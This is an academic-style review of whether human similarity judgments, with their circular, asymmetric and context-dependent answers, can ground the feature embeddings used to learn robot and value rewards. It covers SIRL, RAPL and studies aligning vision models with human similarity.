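McFee and Lanckriet (2010), in *Learning Multi-modal Similarity*, draw a graph in which each pair of items is a node and each answer is an arrow from the more similar pair to the less similar one. They treat circles in this graph as label noise and remove them before training. Their data came from a web survey in which people saw a musical artist's name and chose the most similar of ten others. Of the 7,915 comparisons in the training set, 1,332 directly contradicted another comparison. Removing these left 6,583, and removing longer circles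 and redundant comparisons left 4,401. The cleaning made little difference to accuracy. With artists' biographies as input, their more flexible model predicted 75.4% of test comparisons correctly after training on the full set and 76.0% after training on the cleaned set.

Finding the largest set of answers without a circle is computationally intractable in general, so McFee and Lanckriet add answers in random order and skip any that would complete a circle. This does little harm when the circle comes from a slip of attention. But if the person reliably gives all three answers about T, the procedure drops one of them at random. If it drops "C over A", the two remaining answers imply that A is more similar to T than C is, so the loss can fall to zero on a map that contradicts an answer the person gives every time.

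A set without circles can still contain mistakes, since a wrong answer needn't complete a circle. Earlier researchers had reduced the artist data to 9,107 comparisons by taking majority votes and removing circles. *Robust Ordinal Embedding from Contaminated Relative Comparisons* (2018) uses this version and argues that it still contains outliers. *Relative Comparison Kernel Learning with Auxiliary Kernels* (2013) mentions another option, which is to ask the same source the conflicting questions again. This resolves a circle that came from a slip, so a circle that comes back probably has another cause.

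### Telling circles from random error

A high loss after training doesn't show what caused it. Attarian and colleagues' best bird model mispredicted 9.7% of choices. They suggest that intransitive answers, which their models can't fit, may be one reason even their largest models didn't overfit badly. Disagreements between people and careless slips could account for the same errors.

Repeated questions can separate these explanations. Jain and colleagues show that the expected logistic loss on a question is the sum of two parts. The entropy of the answers measures how unpredictable they are, and no model can remove it. The rest, called the KL divergence, measures how far the map's predicted share is from the real one. Repetition gives an estimate of the share p, and the entropy follows from it:

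H(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The table applies this to four people who answer the same three questions about T many times. The figures are averages per answer for the best possible map.

| How the person answers | Lowest loss | Entropy | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| In a circle, 90% of the time on each question | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| In a circle, every time | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
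| A over B 90%, B over C 90%, A over C 98.8% | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0 |

The first three people produce the same loss. We have to repeat the questions to learn that one of them has no opinion, while the other two have firm opinions that no distance can represent.

A map can also fit poorly for other reasons, for example because it has too few dimensions, the network is poorly trained, or the shares don't follow the logistic formula. Adding dimensions fixes the first problem, and searching directly for circles avoids all three because it needs no map. A circle is convincing only if each answer in it has a reliable majority. Someone with no preference between two options, asked eight times, has about a 3.5% chance of choosing a particular one at least seven times, so a search through thousands of possible circles will find some by chance.

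*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) develops a test of this kind for three items, each serving as the anchor in turn. The test estimates the probability that the underlying shares are compatible with a symmetric distance. In simulations with reliable judges, two to four repetitions of each question were enough. Victor and colleagues found that asking each question twice before moving on to new ones gave the most information per answer, but subtler violations may need eight or more repetitions.

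They also applied the test to four people. All four judged visual textures and two also judged faces, each giving 28,000 comparisons per set of images. The probability of compatibility was usually above 90% for a typical triplet, compared with 75% before any data. Participants ranked eight images at a time by similarity to a reference, so no single trial could produce a circle around one reference like the one with the wedges.

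A third experiment, on brightness, gave similar results but is not evidence for symmetry, because it used odd-one-out questions, which are equivalent to pick-two queries. With x as the anchor, y beats z only if people name z as the odd one out more often than y. A circle would require them to name z more often than y, y more often than x, and x more often than z, which is impossible. Pick-two data therefore always pass this test, though they can still contain circles of four or more items, such as T and its three options.

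The repetitions have to come from the same person. Suppose three people rank the options by similarity to T as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A. The pooled answers form a cycle, although no one person's answers do. The artist survey pooled the answers of 1,032 users, so its contradictions don't show that any individual was inconsistent.

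Agreement between people is a common but rough substitute for repetition. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people compared the names of reptiles and tools, and a three-dimensional embedding predicted 75% of the answers held back for testing. This matched the average agreement between participants, but if 75% is how often two people give the same answer, a perfect model could still do better. When a share p of people give the majority answer, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², whereas a model that always predicts the majority answer is right with probability p. If every question had the same split, 75% agreement would mean p = 0.85. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 75% and 85%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions, and the embedding could be up to ten points short of it.

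Some datasets leave out contested comparisons. *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* (2026) evaluates its method on 879 anchored music comparisons, which remained after earlier researchers removed triplets with low agreement from an original set of 4,000. The method's 81% accuracy therefore applies to comparisons on which listeners largely agreed. Context effects and differences between listeners would be easiest to find in the 3,121 removed triplets.

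## Do reward features need a metric similarity?

An embedding can misplace many behaviours and still support a good reward. How accurate it has to be depends on what we mean by saying that similarity judgments can ground a reward. The weak claim is that the judgments are evidence about which features matter to people. The strong claim is that the embedding's geometry is the person's own representation, so the distance between two behaviours in the embedding matches how different they seem to that person.

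Bobu and colleagues rely on both the weak and the strong sense. The premise of *SIRL*, that behaviours seem similar if the features that matter are similar, needs only the weak sense. But they also describe their goal as "reconstructing the user's representation", which is the strong sense. The evidence that human similarity is not a metric counts mainly against the strong sense.

### When answers determine a map

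The strong sense assumes that people have a fixed geometry in mind and that their answers reveal it. Mathematicians have largely settled when answers reveal such a geometry, if it exists. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture dating from the 1960s that knowing which of any two distances is greater is enough to reconstruct a large set of points approximately. The answers leave open only the reconstruction's position, orientation and scale, and whether it is a mirror image.

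Answers without numbers can determine a shape. Suppose eleven trajectories lie on a line at heights 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, and a person says which member of each pair a new trajectory is more similar to. Each answer shows on which side of the pair's midpoint the new trajectory lies. The midpoints are half a unit apart, so the answers confine it to a stretch half a unit long. If the known trajectories were a tenth of a unit apart, the stretch would be a twentieth of a unit long. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* that some uncertainty about positions always remains with finitely many items, and they prove similar uniqueness results for points on a sphere.

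*Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) extended the proof to comparisons that share an item, as in an anchored query. The result still assumes that the items are points in a space with a known number of dimensions, that they densely fill a connected region as more are added, and that every comparison is available and correct. Real data contain far fewer comparisons. The ten people in the *SIRL* user study answered 1,000 similarity queries in total, 100 each, whereas just 100 trajectories form 161,700 sets of three. A pick-two answer also gives only two of the three anchored comparisons in a set.

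More answers would fix the shortage of data, but they wouldn't help if the person's judgments don't come from a geometry. Some non-metric judgments do come from one. Arias-Castro's theorem allows dissimilarity to be any increasing function of distance, even if that function is unknown. Squared distance is such a function, so if a person's dissimilarities violate the triangle inequality only because they behave like squared distances, the person's answers would still determine the map. Asymmetric judgments, circular choices and shifts with context, however, break the theorem's assumptions.

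A model of random error cannot account for these effects either. Jain and colleagues allow for wrong answers, but they assume that each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. But someone who overlooks the laptop whenever the heights vary widely will give the same answers each time the question comes up.

People also may not have a fixed geometry to find. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the brain's response to a stimulus changes with attention, repetition and context, so a single response is an incomplete representation of that stimulus. The strong sense may be a reasonable approximation for one person doing one task with a fixed set of items, but the context effects described earlier are good reason to doubt that it holds in general.

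### What a reward needs

The weak sense requires much less. In their 2024 survey, Bobu and colleagues propose to judge an embedding by how easily a person's features can be recovered from it. If f(A) lists the values of those features for a behaviour A, the error is

min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ(A) − f(A)‖²

where F is a table of weights and the sum runs over behaviours. They also penalize the number of dimensions, since spare ones may hold irrelevant properties. They restrict the recovery to a linear map because learning a more complicated one could take a great many labelled examples.

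If the error is zero, any reward that is linear in the person's features is also linear in the embedding:

R(A) = θᵀf(A) = θᵀFᵀφ(A) = (Fθ)ᵀφ(A)

The person's weights θ become the weights Fθ, which training can learn from preferences without knowing F.

Suppose a person wants the mug low over the table and far from the laptop, so their reward is R = −2f₁ + f₂, where f₁ is the mug's height and f₂ is its distance from the laptop. The embedding stretches height tenfold and adds height to laptop distance, so φ₁ = 10f₁ and φ₂ = f₁ + f₂. The same reward is then −0.3φ₁ + φ₂.

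| Trajectory | Height f₁ | Laptop distance f₂ | φ₁ | φ₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the person's features, B is closer to A than C is, with squared distances of 0.25 and 4. In the embedding, the squared distances are 25.25 and 4, so C is closer. The embedding therefore reverses which of the two is more similar to A, but it can still represent the reward exactly.

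Any invertible linear distortion, meaning one that can be undone, is harmless in this way. The same is true in reward models for chatbots. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), for example, proposes features shared by all users, with a separate vector of weights for each person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, in which users share a few directions of reward and weight them differently. They show that one can mix these directions by any invertible transformation and adjust the weights to keep every score the same. They therefore interpret only the combined reward directions, which the mixing does not change.

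Two mixtures of two features lose nothing, but an embedding with only one mixture, such as φ = f₁ + f₂, loses information. B, at height 0.5 and laptop distance 0, has the same φ as a trajectory D at height 0 and laptop distance 0.5. The person's rewards for them are −1 and 0.5, but no function of φ, however complex, can give them different scores. The Bradley-Terry model will therefore predict a 50% chance of either choice, whatever the person answers.

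A missing feature can make a robot pursue its reward in absurd ways. Bobu and colleagues give the well-known example of a sweeping robot rewarded for the dust it collects. Its best strategy is to dump the dust on the floor and sweep it up again, because its representation has no feature for the dust it adds.

A reward therefore needs just a relaxed version of one metric rule, identity. Two behaviours may share a point only if they agree on every feature that matters. The reward takes the positions of the points as its input, so the human judgments behind those positions don't have to be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality.

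### Why a mixture of contexts can help

If weak grounding depends on keeping every feature, a shift in context can be useful. Suppose a person's dissimilarity adds up squared differences in height and laptop distance, Δ₁² and Δ₂², with weights that depend on the context. When fragile cups cover the table, the weights are 1 and 0.1. When the laptop is open, they are 0.1 and 1:

d₁ = Δ₁² + 0.1 · Δ₂²

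d₂ = 0.1 · Δ₁² + Δ₂²

If trajectory B differs from trajectory A only by 1 in height, and trajectory C differs from A only by 1 in laptop distance, then C is more similar to A in the first context and B is more similar to A in the second. No single distance can reproduce both answers, so the strong sense fails. But averaging the dissimilarities from the two contexts gives 0.55 · Δ₁² + 0.55 · Δ₂², which weights the two features equally.

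The first context alone barely reflects laptop distance. An embedding that reproduced d₁ would shrink that feature to √0.1, or about 0.32, of its original scale. Rescaling can undo this exactly in theory, but it also magnifies any error in the embedding. The table's last column shows the error in the recovered laptop distance if its coordinate is off by 0.1.

| Share of judgments from each context | Weight of height | Weight of laptop distance | Scale of laptop distance on the map | Error after rescaling |
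|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the first | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 90% first, 10% second | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Half from each | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

Even a 10% share from the second context nearly doubles the weight of the hidden feature.

Averaging the distances is a simplification, because training uses answers, not distances. For the three trajectories above, the pooled answers split evenly, so they provide little information. Other queries still show that both features matter. If the third trajectory differs from A by only 0.2 in laptop distance, it is the more similar one in both contexts, and if it differs by 4, it is the less similar one in both.

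Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a related problem with measuring how well two representations match. A system may represent two signals equally well and use them equally often, yet one may change the representation much less. A measure based on straight-line distance then gives that signal too little weight. Laptop distance has this problem in the first context, so a representation could score highly for matching people's similarity judgments there and still give a poor estimate of a feature that the reward needs.

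### A feature that nobody notices

Pooling contexts helps only if each feature influences some of the answers. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should stay well away from a hot one. They argue that the person's preference for safety is the same in both cases and the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters. When the stove is off, it makes no practical difference whether the robot is two steps away or ten.

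Now suppose that people give all their similarity judgments while the stove is off. They compare trajectories by height and laptop distance alone, with fixed weights, and never contradict themselves. Their similarity is a straight-line distance between the two feature values, and with enough answers the uniqueness theorem guarantees that the right map will emerge. But that map has no place for the stove. If the reward should be

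R = −2f₁ + f₂ − 100 · f₃

where f₃ is 1 when the arm passes over a hot burner and 0 otherwise, a dangerous trajectory can share a point with a safe one that is worth 100 points more. The judgments satisfied every metric rule on the features people used, and the reward still fails.

Testing may not reveal the failure. If one trajectory in a thousand passes over a hot burner, a set of 100 preference queries, with 200 trajectories, has an 82% chance of including none that do. Ignoring the burner would make a reward misjudge at most about 0.2% of random pairs. A robot that searches for the highest-scoring trajectory could still choose the route over the burner, for instance because it is the lowest.

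People often overlook properties that don't vary, as the students who compared curves overlooked line thickness. In *Comparison and choice*, Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) report that people typically listed a black circle among white ones as a difference between two figures, but seldom listed having only white circles as a similarity. People comparing trajectories are likely to overlook a stove that is off in all of them.

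Forsey-Smerek and colleagues avoid this particular failure because their list of named features already includes stove distance. A named list can still be incomplete, but an engineer can read it and notice if stove distance is missing, which is much harder with six unnamed coordinates.

### When similar behaviours differ in worth

The stove example suggests a more general objection, which doesn't depend on rare events. People may judge similarity and value in different respects. An edible mushroom and its poisonous lookalike are very similar, but only one is good to eat. A mug that clears the laptop by a centimetre follows almost the same path as one that clips it, but clipping it is much worse. If people have to compare things in some particular respect, as Goodman argued, nothing ensures that they will choose the respects that matter to how they value those things.

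A reward can separate two nearby points, but at a cost. For a linear reward with weights w,

|R(A) − R(B)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖

If the two mugs are 0.01 apart on the map and should differ by 5 points of reward, the length of w must be at least 500. An error of 0.01 in the position of any other trajectory could then change its score by 5 points. A nonlinear reward could be steep only near the laptop's edge, but learning where the edge is would require preference queries about trajectories in that region.

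The evidence that human similarity is not a metric strengthens this objection. The weights a person uses to compare behaviours shift with the task and the items shown. A researcher therefore can't check just once whether those weights cover everything the person values, because a successful check with one set of queries is little evidence about the next.

The *SIRL* experiments can't settle whether people judge similarity by the features that matter for reward, because their design largely ensures that they do. In the simulations, the simulated person judges similarity by the same four features that determine the reward. In the user study, Bobu and colleagues described the two features of interest before asking any questions, and they acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" the participants' representation. Some participants also struggled to trade off the two features, from which Bobu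 and colleagues infer that similarity queries might not be entirely independent of preferences. That would bring the features people use to judge similarity closer to those that matter for reward, but it could also tie the embedding to the preferences people had in mind at the time, when it was meant to serve many different ones.

The objection succeeds against the idea that items close together on the map are equally valuable. The weak sense doesn't require that idea, because a reward only needs the features to be recoverable and can give neighbours very different scores. It does require that everything people value affects some of their similarity judgments. That assumption needs evidence for each kind of task, whether or not similarity follows the metric rules.

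### Are preferences any better?

Supporters of similarity queries can reply that preferences have the same faults as similarity judgments. Medin and colleagues review research on similarity and on decision making, and find parallels between the two in almost every effect they consider.

People's preferences can be circular. In a 1969 study, Tversky offered people a series of gambles. The first paid $5 with a probability of 7 in 24, and each later one paid 25 cents less with a probability 1/24 higher, down to $4 with a probability of 11 in 24. People preferred each gamble to the next, but they preferred the last to the first. One explanation is that they ignored the small differences in probability between neighbours and noticed the large one between the ends. No reward function can reproduce this pattern, so the Bradley-Terry model has the same difficulty with these choices as the triplet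 loss has with circular similarity judgments.

The wording of a question also affects both similarity judgments and preferences. In one of Tversky's studies, 67% of people judged East and West Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanys more different. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences. In a 1992 study by Shafir, one parent in a custody dispute had more good qualities and more bad ones than the other. People tended to choose that parent both when asked who should get custody and when asked who should be denied it.

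This is a good reply to anyone who trusts preferences but rejects similarity judgments for being inconsistent. It doesn't show that preferences and similarity judgments depend on the same features, because parallel processes can still give weight to different properties. Medin and colleagues cite a proposal by the psychologist John Payne that people consider both shared and distinctive features when they make judgments, but focus on distinctive ones when they choose. If two trajectories both keep the mug upright, that makes them more similar but gives no reason to prefer either.

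Medin and colleagues also entertain a bolder idea, that choosing is itself a similarity judgment, in which people compare each option with a standard or an ideal. The reward would then be

R(A) = −c · d(A, I)

where I is the ideal trajectory and c sets the scale. Similarity and value would use the same respects, and the right geometry would save data. In a six-dimensional embedding that had it, a learner would need to find seven numbers: the six coordinates of the ideal, and c. If an unknown linear distortion had stretched the map, the learner would need to find 27, because it takes 21 numbers to describe how the distortion changes squared distances. The extra numbers could come from more preference queries, so even here a correct geometry is helpful and not essential. Whether people choose this way is an open question, and the circular gambles are hard to reconcile with a fixed ideal and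 a fixed distance.

The order of training also limits the reply. If context effects in preference answers give the reward the wrong weights, later preference answers can correct them. But if context effects in similarity answers remove a feature from the embedding, preference answers can't restore it, because *SIRL* freezes the embedding before collecting preferences. For example, a person who sees a hot burner in a preference query will probably choose the safer route, but if φ maps both routes to the same point, that answer can't change how the reward ranks them.

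## What have experiments with similarity-trained features shown?

Researchers can test whether similarity judgments contain the features a reward needs by checking how well rewards built on a similarity-trained embedding work in new cases. Most results so far suggest that they do contain these features. But the similarity answers usually came from a fixed formula or from averages over many people, so few circular choices or context effects could appear in them.

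### Simulated people

Bobu and colleagues tested their method in two simulated worlds with four true features each. In the grid world, the features are the distances to a laptop and two obstacles, and the angle at which the robot holds its cup. In the robot arm world, they are the hand's height above the table, its tilt, its distance from the laptop and its distance from a person. A simulated human answered between 100 and 1,000 similarity queries.

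Bobu and colleagues compared the resulting embedding with four alternatives:

- a network that learned to compress trajectories and reconstruct them, with no human answers
- a network trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards
- a network trained on the preferences of one ideal person who weighs all the features equally
- an untrained network with random weights

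The preference-trained networks received as many answers as the similarity-trained one. Feature prediction error is the average squared error when a linear formula predicts the four true features from the embeddings of new trajectories. Bobu and colleagues measured test preference accuracy by drawing 20 rewards at random, learning each from 10 to 190 preference answers, and counting how many new preferences each learned reward predicted correctly.

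In the grid world, the similarity-trained embedding had the lowest feature prediction error and the highest preference accuracy. It needed more data in the robot arm experiment, where rewards learned from it were no better than guesswork after 100 similarity answers, but it beat every alternative after 1,000. Bobu and colleagues show the sizes of these gains only in graphs.

The untrained network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suspect that preference training picks up correlations that don't hold elsewhere, as in the example of the red boxes. They also found that the similarity-trained embedding worked best frozen, while the alternatives worked best when preference training kept adjusting them. The alternatives could therefore learn missing features from the preference answers, but they still did worse than the similarity-trained embedding.

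The simulated person always picks the two trajectories whose true features are closest, so they never give circular answers or overlook a feature that hardly varies. The simulations therefore assume that similarity is a metric and can't test what happens when it isn't. They show that 1,000 pick-two queries can recover the right features well enough to support new rewards, provided the answers come from a distance over those features.

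### Ten real users

The user study by Bobu and colleagues used the robot arm with only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries and then 100 preference queries about an assigned scenario, such as one in which smoke in the kitchen means the robot should stay high above the table. The researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with the untrained network, which had been the best realistic alternative in the simulations.

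The similarity-trained embedding was about twice as good at predicting the two features. Rewards built on it also predicted more of the users' remaining preferences. Bobu and colleagues then checked whether the embedding works for someone who didn't help train it. They retrained it on nine people's similarity answers and tested it on the tenth person's preferences, repeating this for each person. The results were almost the same.

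Judging from the published test statistics, preference accuracy rose by about 1.1 standard deviations for people who had contributed similarity answers (p = 0.025) and 1.0 for held-out people (p = 0.043). With simulated preferences in place of real ones, the gain was 1.8 standard deviations. Bobu and colleagues say the effect was much smaller than in the full simulations, and attribute this partly to the difficulty of comparing three-dimensional movements on a flat screen. With ten people, a p-value of 0.043 is only modest evidence that the embedding transfers to new users.

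The held-out test is also easier than it sounds, because the tenth person had heard the same description of the two features as the other nine. A stricter test would hold out someone who had decided for themselves which features mattered.

Even with this guidance, some people struggled to trade off the two features. The judgments that changed with the viewpoint are also a small context effect, because the three trajectories stayed the same.

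The similarity-trained embedding did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the embedding may have entangled the two features. Such an embedding could work better for someone who wants the mug high and near the laptop than for someone who cares only about height.

### Human values

Similarity may also help a machine learn moral and social values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions. Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of actions from 0 to 100, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 rated the actions on ten values, such as morality and loyalty, with 20 people per value.

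The learner, or agent, uses kernel regression, which predicts an action's value from the values of similar actions. Suppose that the agent knows that "steal a quarter from the store keeper" scores 10 and "pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe" scores 70, and that these two actions have a similarity of 0. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its similarity is 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to buying coffee, the prediction is

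0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 70 = 22

A language model that gave more weight to the word "pay" might give similarities of 0.3 and 0.7 instead, and the prediction would rise to 52. The method also corrects for overlap when the known actions resemble each other.

In each experiment, the agent trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. At each step, it chose one of ten available actions and received a noisy version of that action's average human rating. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further learning. Wynn and colleagues repeated this with similarity tables from 20 language models. The tables' correlations with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

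The second column of the table shows how closely a model's agreement with human similarity ratings tracked its agent's average score on the unseen actions. The last two columns give the average scores of agents that used the human ratings themselves and of agents that used control ratings, which count two descriptions as similar if they have about the same number of characters.

| What the agent learned | Correlation across language models | Score with human similarity | Score with length similarity |
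|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 71 | 52 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 69 | 43 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 60 | 39 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 54 | 42 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 58 | 40 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 58 | 41 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 72 | 48 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 85 | 51 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 60 | 42 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 66 | 43 |
| Length of the description | – | 48 | 44 |

Among language models, more human-like similarities were associated with better scores for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, so people may agree less about it. But the agent that used human ratings did far better on difficulty than the one that used length, so the exception among language models doesn't show that human similarity is useless for predicting difficulty.

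The length control worked only partly. While the agents were learning, length similarity did better than human similarity when the reward was length itself (80 against 70) and worse on all ten values, as expected. On the unseen actions, it did slightly worse than human similarity even at predicting length, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to how the actions happened to be split into two halves. Length similarity is therefore a weak baseline on the unseen actions, whatever the reward.

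The correlations also come from only 20 language models, which differ in size and training as well as in how human-like their similarities are. In a further experiment that better separates these factors, Wynn and colleagues moved each model's similarity table step by step towards the human one, and performance improved for every model.

This design could not have revealed an asymmetry, because the researchers assumed symmetry and collected ratings in one direction only. Kernel regression also assumes that the similarities are inner products between points. Under that assumption, if two of the three similarities among three items are 0.8 and 0.7, the third must be at least 0.13. Human ratings need not satisfy this bound, though averaging over 20 people may hide individual violations.

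The reward was learned without the 25 "unseen" actions, but people had already compared those actions with all the others. To handle a 51st action, the agent would need 50 new similarity ratings or a model that predicts them. The robot experiments test such predictions, unlike this one, because an embedding trained on trajectories predicts similarity for new trajectories.

### Learning from few examples

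Learning a reward from a few preferences resembles few-shot learning, in which a model learns to recognize a new category from a few pictures. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They call a model aligned if its similarities agree with the human judgments.

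Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering anchored queries about it. If the student's own map disagrees with a share ε of the answers, each answer carries

C = 1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. The student needs at least 1/C answers to learn what one answer would teach a perfectly aligned student.

| Share of answers on which they disagree | Answers needed for one bit |
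|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 8.4 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 70% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees 90% of the time can learn to reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst performance at intermediate levels of disagreement.

The data follow this U-shaped curve. On a set of photographs that tend to fool image models, the five most aligned models were right 60% of the time, the five closest to average alignment 10%, and the five least aligned 31%. Few-shot learning followed a similar pattern. But Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested for the curve using each model's distance from average alignment, whereas their theory puts the low point at 50% disagreement. The least aligned models may have done well for reasons unrelated to reversed answers.

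The study is correlational, since none of the models was trained on the human judgments. After adjusting for ordinary recognition accuracy, the correlations between distance from average alignment and robustness to unusual images ranged from 0.11 to 0.24. The link with few-shot learning was weaker for pictures of clothing than for everyday objects, and weakest for handwritten digits. Similarity judgments about one kind of item may therefore be a poor guide to features for another.

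Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that alignment predicted performance best when they used the sizes of people's similarity ratings, not only their order. The sizes seem to contain useful information that a triplet loss, which uses only the order, ignores. This doesn't show that the ratings obey the triangle inequality.

Human-like similarity isn't necessary for good performance. *BEiT*, a family of image models in the same study, had very low alignment but was still good at few-shot learning. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and other changes that usually improve image classification consistently reduced agreement with human perception.

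### Similarity defined by preference

RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning) is a method for robots that learn from video. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) define the robot's representation as aligned with a person's if both give the same answers to anchored similarity queries. For training, they use rankings by reward instead of collecting similarity judgments. A simulated person ranks three videos, and training treats the best as the anchor, the second best as similar to it and the worst as dissimilar.

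This assumes that similarity and value depend on the same respects. Suppose a robot should pick up a bag of chips by its edges. One bad video shows it crushing the bag, and another shows it dropping it. A viewer would find the two failures very different, but the training only requires each to be the right distance from better videos, so both could end up at the same point in the embedding. That does no harm if the two failures are equally bad, but a later user who minds only crushing would need a distinction that the embedding may have lost.

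A new video gets a higher reward when its frames more closely match those of a good demonstration. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push objects together to a goal. With 150 rankings, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as a robot trained on the true reward, while every alternative stayed near 10% or below. Several of the alternatives used the same matching procedure with other image features, so most of the gain seems to come from how the features were trained. With 25 rankings, RAPL still succeeded about 45% of the time.

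Tian and colleagues also trained the features on videos of one robot arm and used them to train a different arm. The correlation between learned and true rewards fell from 0.59 to 0.47, but the second arm still succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that the features transfer to a new body, though the experiment didn't test transfer to a new preference, because the person wanted the same thing from both robots.

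In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) then used real preferences and a real robot. They collected 20 rankings for each of three tasks, used the learned reward to generate 200 more, and trained the robot on those. The table shows how often the robot acted as the user wanted in 15 trials. The direct method predicts reward from images without training the features first.

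| Task | Before training | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct method, 20 rankings | Direct method, 60 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pick up a bag of chips by its edges | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A gap of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so RAPL's lead over the direct method with 60 rankings is clear only for the chips. The results support learning features before rewards, but they aren't evidence about similarity judgments, because the experiments didn't collect any.

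### When fitting human similarity hurts

Vision researchers train models on real similarity judgments, usually from odd-one-out (pick-two) questions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a linear transformation of a model's features, fitted to such answers, also improved predictions of people's answers for new images. The transformation carried over to a different task, in which people show similarity by arranging pictures on a screen.

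*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that simple transformations fitted to human similarity judgments make models worse at other tasks, while a version that preserves the relations between close neighbours avoids this loss. It also cites work in which models trained on human judgments of image similarity became better at counting objects, finding particular items and outlining objects.

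Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fitted a large image model, the teacher, to people's odd-one-out answers about 1,854 objects. They then used the teacher to label many new sets of three photographs and trained seven other models to reproduce its similarities.

In 32 of 40 comparisons, the trained models became better at recognizing categories from a single example. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that tend to fool image models. Results were mixed for blurred or noisy photographs and for drawings and sculptures.

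The clearest losses came from the simpler method of fitting a linear transformation directly to the human answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested it on new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. When the three photographs showed different kinds of things, the transformation improved all seven models by 5 to 24 points. When all three came from one category, such as three dogs, it made five of the seven models worse by 1 to 8 points.

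The original answers mostly concerned objects of different kinds. A person comparing a dog, a hammer and a cake has no reason to consider the length of the dog's coat, so a map fitted to such answers may shrink that feature. This matches Goldstone and colleagues' finding that people rely more on properties that vary among the options. The experiment isn't a clean test of context, because the photographs changed along with the comparisons.

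The full method avoided these losses, but human judgments explain only part of its success. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained models to copy the teacher before it had learned from any human answers. This raised the smallest model's accuracy on photographs from one category from 51.3% to 58.8%, while copying the human-trained teacher raised it to 58.9%. Human answers made more difference when the photographs showed different kinds of things, where accuracy was 67.1% with them and 58.8% without them.

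The teacher assigns each pair of photographs a fixed, symmetric similarity, so its labels can't be circular even if people's answers are. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context, but the teacher still predicted 61.7% of people's odd-one-out answers. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the estimated ceiling was 66.7%, so a fixed similarity approximates these answers well.

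Human-like similarity may also make features easier to inspect, and an engineer who can interpret the features is more likely to notice that the stove is missing. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models. People found models more interpretable if the models' similarities matched human judgments about broad categories, but matching judgments of fine visual detail made no such difference. Six models is a small sample.

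### What the tests of generalization covered

"Generalization" means different things in these studies. It can mean that a reward works for behaviours nobody has judged, for people who answered no similarity questions, for new preferences, or when the context in which people judge similarity changes. The table lists these claims separately.

| Experiment | New behaviours | New people | New rewards | New contexts |
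|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues, simulations | Yes | No | Yes, 20 | No |
| Bobu and colleagues, user study | Yes | Yes, each of ten in turn | Yes, on the same two features | No |
| Wynn and colleagues | New to the reward only | No | Yes, ten values | No |
| Sucholutsky and Griffiths | Yes, new images | No | No reward | No |
| Tian and colleagues, simulations | Yes, and new robot bodies | No | No | No |
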